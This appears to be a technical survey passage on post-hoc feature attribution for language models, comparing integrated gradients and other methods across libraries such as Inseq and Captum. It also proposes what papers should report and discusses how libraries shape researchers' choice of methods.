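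The problem also affects language models. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that token scores from different methods can differ strongly on the same input, and that few researchers have studied why. It also cites a study of software defect prediction in which methods disagreed most about which features were in the top few, less about the overall ranking, and least about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. That study didn't test language models, but if the pattern holds for text, "this word supported the answer" is a safer claim than "this was the most important word". The safer claim needs signed scores, which Inseq doesn't show by default.

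*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure different effects, such as changes from different baselines, and not because some are better than others. This explanation is plausible because scores from a single method disagree just as much when its settings change. *The Attribution Contract* changed one setting of integrated gradients at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens:

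| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated prefix scored and not scored | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Agreement was lowest between log probability, the default target of Captum's language model classes, and probability, the default in Inseq. A researcher who runs integrated gradients in both libraries with default settings could therefore find that only about two of the top five prompt tokens match, even though both libraries use the same underlying code.

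These figures may overstate the effect for other models. The target changes how much weight integrated gradients gives to each point between the baseline and the input, and OLMoE's gradients along that path are unusually erratic. Repeating the comparison on a model without alternative sub-networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the target itself.

Before attributing a disagreement to the methods themselves, researchers should match the target, baseline, scored tokens and aggregation as far as the methods allow. If the results still disagree, the methods may be measuring different things. A plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to a word's embedding, while ablation measures the effect of removing the word, so both can be right. In that case, the average of their scores would measure neither effect. If both methods are supposed to measure the same thing, a faithfulness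 test is a better way to choose between them than counting how many methods agree.

### Factual recall in GPT-2

Sarti and colleagues give an example of a different method supporting an earlier conclusion. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how GPT2-XL completes statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the embeddings of the subject, here "Eiffel Tower", to remove the information the model needed. They then restored the original internal values at particular layers and tokens and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. The values at the subject's last token were important early in the network, which suggested that the model recalls the fact there.

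Sarti and colleagues approached the question with a method they call contrastive attribution tracing. For each layer and token, they multiplied the internal values by the gradient of the difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, such as "Rome". They applied the method to 1,000 statements from the dataset that Meng and colleagues had used. It takes one forward and one backward pass per statement. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, so restoring each position separately in a ten-token statement would take about 480 forward passes.

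Sarti and colleagues report that their results "closely match" those of Meng and colleagues. The results support the same conclusion, though the two methods measure different things. Meng and colleagues intervened in the model and observed the effect, while a gradient only estimates the effect of a small change. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the causal guarantees of the original.

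Sarti and colleagues judged the match by placing two heat maps one above the other, and the paper's main text gives no correlation or other measure of similarity. Part of the resemblance was to be expected, because both maps show high scores for the final token in the last layers. They call this obvious, since the model makes its prediction from that position. The early peak at the subject's last token is the only informative part. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, Inseq's version of the example reproduces "some observations" from the original study, which seems a safer description.

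A stronger test would compute both maps for each statement, leave out the final token and report the rank correlation between the remaining scores. Averages over 1,000 statements can look alike even if the two methods often disagree about individual ones. Repeating the comparison on another model would also show whether gradients are a reliable shortcut beyond GPT2-XL.

### What a paper should report

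*The Attribution Contract* asks researchers to state which model score they explain, what they hold fixed, which output they explain, how the model generated it and which inputs can receive scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds the choices inside the method, such as the baseline and the way it alters the input. Anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers also needs the software and numerical settings:

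| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Software | Exact versions of the attribution library, Transformers and PyTorch, and any changes to their code |
| Model | Name and revision, numerical precision, quantisation, attention implementation and, for mixture-of-experts models, whether the choice of sub-networks was fixed |
| Prompt | Full text, chat template and token IDs, including start markers |
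| Output text | Whether the model generated it or the researcher supplied it, the generation settings and the token IDs |
| Attribution target | Logit, probability, log probability or another function, for one token or the whole answer, and any foil with its alignment |
| Scored inputs | Whether the prompt, generated prefix and special tokens could receive scores, and how the prompt was divided into features |
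| Baseline | The exact vector, token or replacement text, and the target's value at the baseline |
| Method | Number and position of integration points, or number of samples, weights, penalties and random seeds |
| Aggregation | Rules for combining embedding dimensions, tokens and words, whether signs were kept, and any rescaling |
| Checks | Completeness error, variation between seeds and faithfulness results, where they apply |
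| Comparison with other results | Rank correlation, number of top tokens compared and their overlap, and whether the implementations share code |
| Data | Raw signed scores for at least a few texts, so that others can find the first difference |

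## How shared libraries have influenced the choice of methods

When they introduced Inseq, Sarti and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected generated text partly because they lacked tools for it. Libraries may also influence which methods researchers use, since switching to another method in Inseq means changing a name, which takes seconds, while implementing one from a paper can take weeks.

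If shared libraries strongly influence the choice of methods, a method should become more common after a library adds it, and methods without usable code should stay rare even if they do well in tests. Papers should also mostly keep the library's default settings. A proper test would count the methods used in several hundred papers from before and after each release. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence consists of download figures, individual papers and the histories of particular methods.

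### Download figures

According to Ecosyste.ms, Captum had 417,572 downloads from PyPI in one month. A page generated from Sarti and colleagues' repository lists 293 for Inseq. Captum's download count is more than 1,400 times Inseq's, but it has only about 12 times as many stars on GitHub (5,388 against 432). Many of Captum's downloads are probably automatic, because installing a package that depends on Captum also downloads it. Captum's users also include people who explain image models and classifiers. Download and star counts don't record which methods people ran.

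### Six papers that used Inseq

In *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023), Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues studied why translation models get the gender of occupations wrong. *LLMCheckup* (2024) presents a chat interface for asking about a model's behaviour, and *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) tests explanations of a model's classifications. ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, shows attribution scores alongside two analyses of the model's internals. Shilpika and colleagues used Inseq to run existing methods for comparison, as did Huang and Chan.

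These six papers are a convenience sample. Two are on Inseq's list of publications, and Nils Feldhus, one of Inseq's developers, co-wrote LLMCheckup and ELIA. None of the six used Captum directly. A dash means the paper's description of its attribution methods doesn't specify the setting.

| Paper | Methods run in Inseq | Output explained | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attanasio and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Each translated word | Largest absolute score among a word's tokens, then L2 norm |
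| *LLMCheckup* | Input × gradient, attention, LIME, integrated gradients | – | – |
| *Evaluating Human Alignment* | Attention, plain gradients, input × gradient | The label word the model wrote | – |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Input × gradient, GradientSHAP, LIME, occlusion, ReAGent | – | – |
| Huang and Chan | Several, including integrated gradients and ReAGent | The generated output | – |
| Eidt and Feldhus | Plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion | Each generated token | – |

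The list of methods proves little by itself, because researchers using Inseq can only choose from the methods it includes. The omissions are more informative. Inseq already had DeepLIFT and discretized integrated gradients in 2023, but none of the five papers that list all their methods used either, so adding a method to a library doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

Some evidence suggests that researchers keep the defaults. Attanasio and colleagues combined their scores with the two rules that Inseq applies by default. Huang and Chan kept the default hyperparameters for every Inseq method except integrated gradients and ReAGent, whose hyperparameters they changed to save memory or computing time. None of the six descriptions specifies whether the target was a logit, a probability or a log probability. If the researchers kept the default for that setting, they explained plain probabilities.

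The choice of methods can narrow when developers build one tool on top of another. Eidt and Feldhus built ELIA on Inseq, which has twelve attribution methods, and selected three that they call established. ELIA's users can choose only among those three.

Software can also limit which models researchers explain. Shilpika and colleagues left the OLMo models out of their comparison figures because the current version of Inseq didn't implement those models, although their own method worked on them. But ELIA uses Inseq with OLMo-2, so the problem may have been limited to one version, or a programmer may have been able to work around it.

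### Papers that name no library

If Inseq and Captum were the main reason for the popularity of integrated gradients and input × gradient, these methods should be less common in papers that don't use the libraries. Several examples suggest otherwise:

- *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compares token removal, gradient norms, input × gradient and integrated gradients.
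- *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find which words make a model classify a prompt as a test rather than real use.
- *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* also uses integrated gradients.
- *ABLE* (2026) uses input × gradient to build a numerical profile of each language model.

None of these papers names a library where it describes these methods, though the researchers may have used one. Integrated gradients dates from 2017, three years before the Captum paper, so its popularity may be a reason libraries include it and not only a result of its inclusion.

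Researchers also use methods from outside the best-known libraries. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a study of gender-neutral translation, and *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) both use AttnLRP, which neither Inseq nor Captum's language model classes offer. The translation study uses it for its reported faithfulness and plausibility. However, AttnLRP has its own library, LXT, so these papers don't show that a method can spread without usable code.

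### Contrastive attribution

Yin and Neubig published contrastive attribution for language models in 2022, and Inseq added it in version 0.4.0 in 2023. According to Ecosyste.ms, that version had one contrastive target, `contrast_prob_diff`, a difference in probabilities presented as Yin and Neubig's method. Their original target was apparently a difference in logits, which behaves differently. Inseq offered both by version 0.6.0, but *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus et al., 2024) still illustrates the idea by subtracting the probability of "crying" from that of "barking". People who learn the method from Inseq are therefore likely to start with the probability version.

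The clearest use of contrastive targets in Inseq is by its own developers. They built the attribute-context command on PECoRe, a method Sarti and three colleagues developed to detect when a model relies on context. None of the six papers in the table describes using contrastive targets.

Attanasio and colleagues had a particularly good reason to use a contrastive target, because they wanted to explain why a model preferred one gender inflection to another. Inseq already supported contrastive targets when their paper appeared in October 2023, but they describe scoring each translated word on its own. *Evaluation Awareness* does use a contrastive target, the logit difference between the labels "Evaluation" and "Deployment", but does not mention Inseq.

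*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends contrastive attribution to speech translation, a task Inseq doesn't support. It examines words whose gender depends on the speaker, such as the words for "curious" in Italian and Spanish. For English-to-French translation, scores based on the difference between the correct and incorrect forms had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive scores, while scores based on a relative comparison of the two forms had a correlation of 0.33.

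The same study then deleted the highest-scoring parts of the audio and checked how often the model still produced the word in either gender. With the difference-based scores, this share fell below 20% after 2% of the audio features were deleted, while with the relative scores it was still above 30% after 20% were deleted. The difference-based scores seem to have been highest for the parts needed to produce the word at all, rather than those that determined its gender. If the difference was between plain probabilities, users of `contrast_prob_diff` may have the same problem, because an unlikely foil has almost no effect on that target.

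### ReAGent

ReAGent moved from paper to library much faster. Zhao and Shan's preprint appeared in February 2024, and Inseq 0.6.0 included the method in April. The release notes credit Gabriele Sarti and two GitHub users, casszhao and xuan25, with adding it. The original ReAGent code is also under the name casszhao, so at least one of the paper's authors almost certainly helped add the method to Inseq. Zhao and Shan already knew the library because, according to Sarti and colleagues, they had used its methods as baselines.

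Both papers in the table that used ReAGent did so to evaluate attribution methods. *Evaluating Human Alignment* and ELIA appeared after Inseq had added ReAGent, but neither used it. This suggests that adding a method to a library makes it easier to compare with other methods, but doesn't necessarily lead to wider use.

One reason may be that ReAGent requires a lot of computation. Huang and Chan limited it to two probes of at most 32 steps each, or 64 steps in total, while the example in Inseq's release notes allows eight probes of up to 3,000 steps each, or 24,000 in total. A poor score with so few steps would be weak evidence against the version that Zhao and Shan tested, even though both are called ReAGent.

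Pramanik and Bastian also adopt ReAGent's tests, evaluating HETA on the same three datasets with the same two measures of faithfulness. Five of their six integrated gradients scores for GPT-J 6B match Zhao and Shan's averages over six models, and the other differs by 0.01. Their six ContextCite scores for GPT-J exactly match Zhao and Shan's averages for input × gradient, a different method.

Such a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The numbers may have been copied from the earlier paper by mistake, with one method mislabelled. Unless Pramanik and Bastian can explain the match, these results shouldn't count as new evidence about either method.

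### Other reasons for choosing a method

The reason researchers give most clearly for choosing a method is how much computation it needs. *ABLE* uses input × gradient partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example, and because the formula is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Zhao and Shan left greedy search, an earlier method for generated text, out of their main comparison because it requires fine-tuning the model, which even a perfect library implementation wouldn't have avoided. They tested it only on a small GPT-2 model.

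A method's reputation also affects whether researchers choose it. Attanasio and colleagues describe integrated gradients as commonly used, and *LLMCheckup* calls its four methods representative. Researchers may choose familiar methods because they expect reviewers to ask for them, but few papers would give that reason, and none of these does.

*Evaluating Human Alignment* shows how these influences can combine. It selects "three available options" in Inseq, citing earlier studies that found them faithful and the fact that they need little computation. At least one of those studies, by Atanasova and colleagues, tested the methods on classifiers rather than on text generation.

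Researchers disagree about which attribution method works best. A shared library makes such disagreements easier to investigate, but it can't settle them. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to decide how to adjust a model's internal values while it generates text, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs", because inputs along the path from a zero baseline are unlike anything the model normally receives.

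According to Eidt and Feldhus, many researchers have also moved from scoring input tokens to studying the model's internals, partly because of doubts about attention weights and saliency maps. One of ELIA's other two pages compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known tasks, and the other traces how information passes between internal features. In a study, 18 computer science undergraduates rated both pages significantly better than the attribution page. The attribution heatmap had the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5.

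The students still seem to have understood the pages. On a quiz about all three, they averaged at least 95% at every level of experience, though the questions may have been too easy to reveal confusion. The low rating might help explain why people choose other kinds of tools, but not why they prefer one attribution method to another.

Researchers have moved toward studying model internals, but they still use the older methods. Arora and colleagues use integrated gradients and input × gradient to score attention heads and feed-forward blocks. On four grammar tasks, the two methods scored within 0.04 of each other. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while input × gradient scored 0.14 on each. A method that works well on one kind of task may therefore be a poor default for another.

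### The case for and against standardisation

The main advantage of a shared library is that two papers using the same method can run the same calculation. Without one, even simple methods vary. To remove a token, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* stops every layer from attending to it. Yin and Neubig set the token's embedding to zero, and Inseq's occlusion method replaces it with the unknown-word token. Differences in results may therefore come more from how the token was removed than from the models.

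A shared implementation also leaves fewer places for mistakes. *Evaluation Awareness* describes averaging the gradients over 50 points and multiplying the result by the original embedding, which is correct only if the baseline is zero. Captum's default calculation works with any baseline.

The disadvantage is that many papers may adopt an unsuitable default. Attanasio and colleagues' results show what an unsigned score can hide. They measured how much the English pronoun contributed to the translated occupation. These are their averages for mT0's Spanish translations of occupations that run against gender stereotypes:

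| Correct gender | Score of the pronoun | Translations with the correct gender |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.201 | 11.5% |
| Male | 0.177 | 86.0% |

The pronoun scored higher for women, although the model nearly always got their gender wrong. The score has no sign, so it can't show whether "she" made the feminine form more or less likely. Attanasio and colleagues compared correct and incorrect translations and found that the pronoun contributed more to the correct ones. They conclude that the model overlooks the pronoun when it makes a mistake. Signed contrastive scores would test that conclusion more directly.

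Their control word raises another doubt. It was "The", the first word of the sentence, which should matter much less to the translated occupation than the English occupation does. But "The" had the higher average score in 14 of the 16 groups they report. *Jacobian Scopes* found a similar pattern when it combined integrated gradients with an L2 norm, with very high scores for the earliest tokens. It attributes this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of their content. The models have different designs, so the cause may not be the same. Still, anyone who uses Inseq's default aggregation with integrated gradients should check whether the first token's score is suspiciously high.

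A bug in a shared library can affect many papers at once, but one correction can fix it for everyone who updates. LLMCheckup, which offers LIME through Inseq, appeared in January 2024, weeks after Inseq 0.5.0 corrected LIME's output. A reader needs to know which version of Inseq it used to tell whether its LIME scores include the error. Sarti and colleagues ask researchers to name the release when they cite Inseq.
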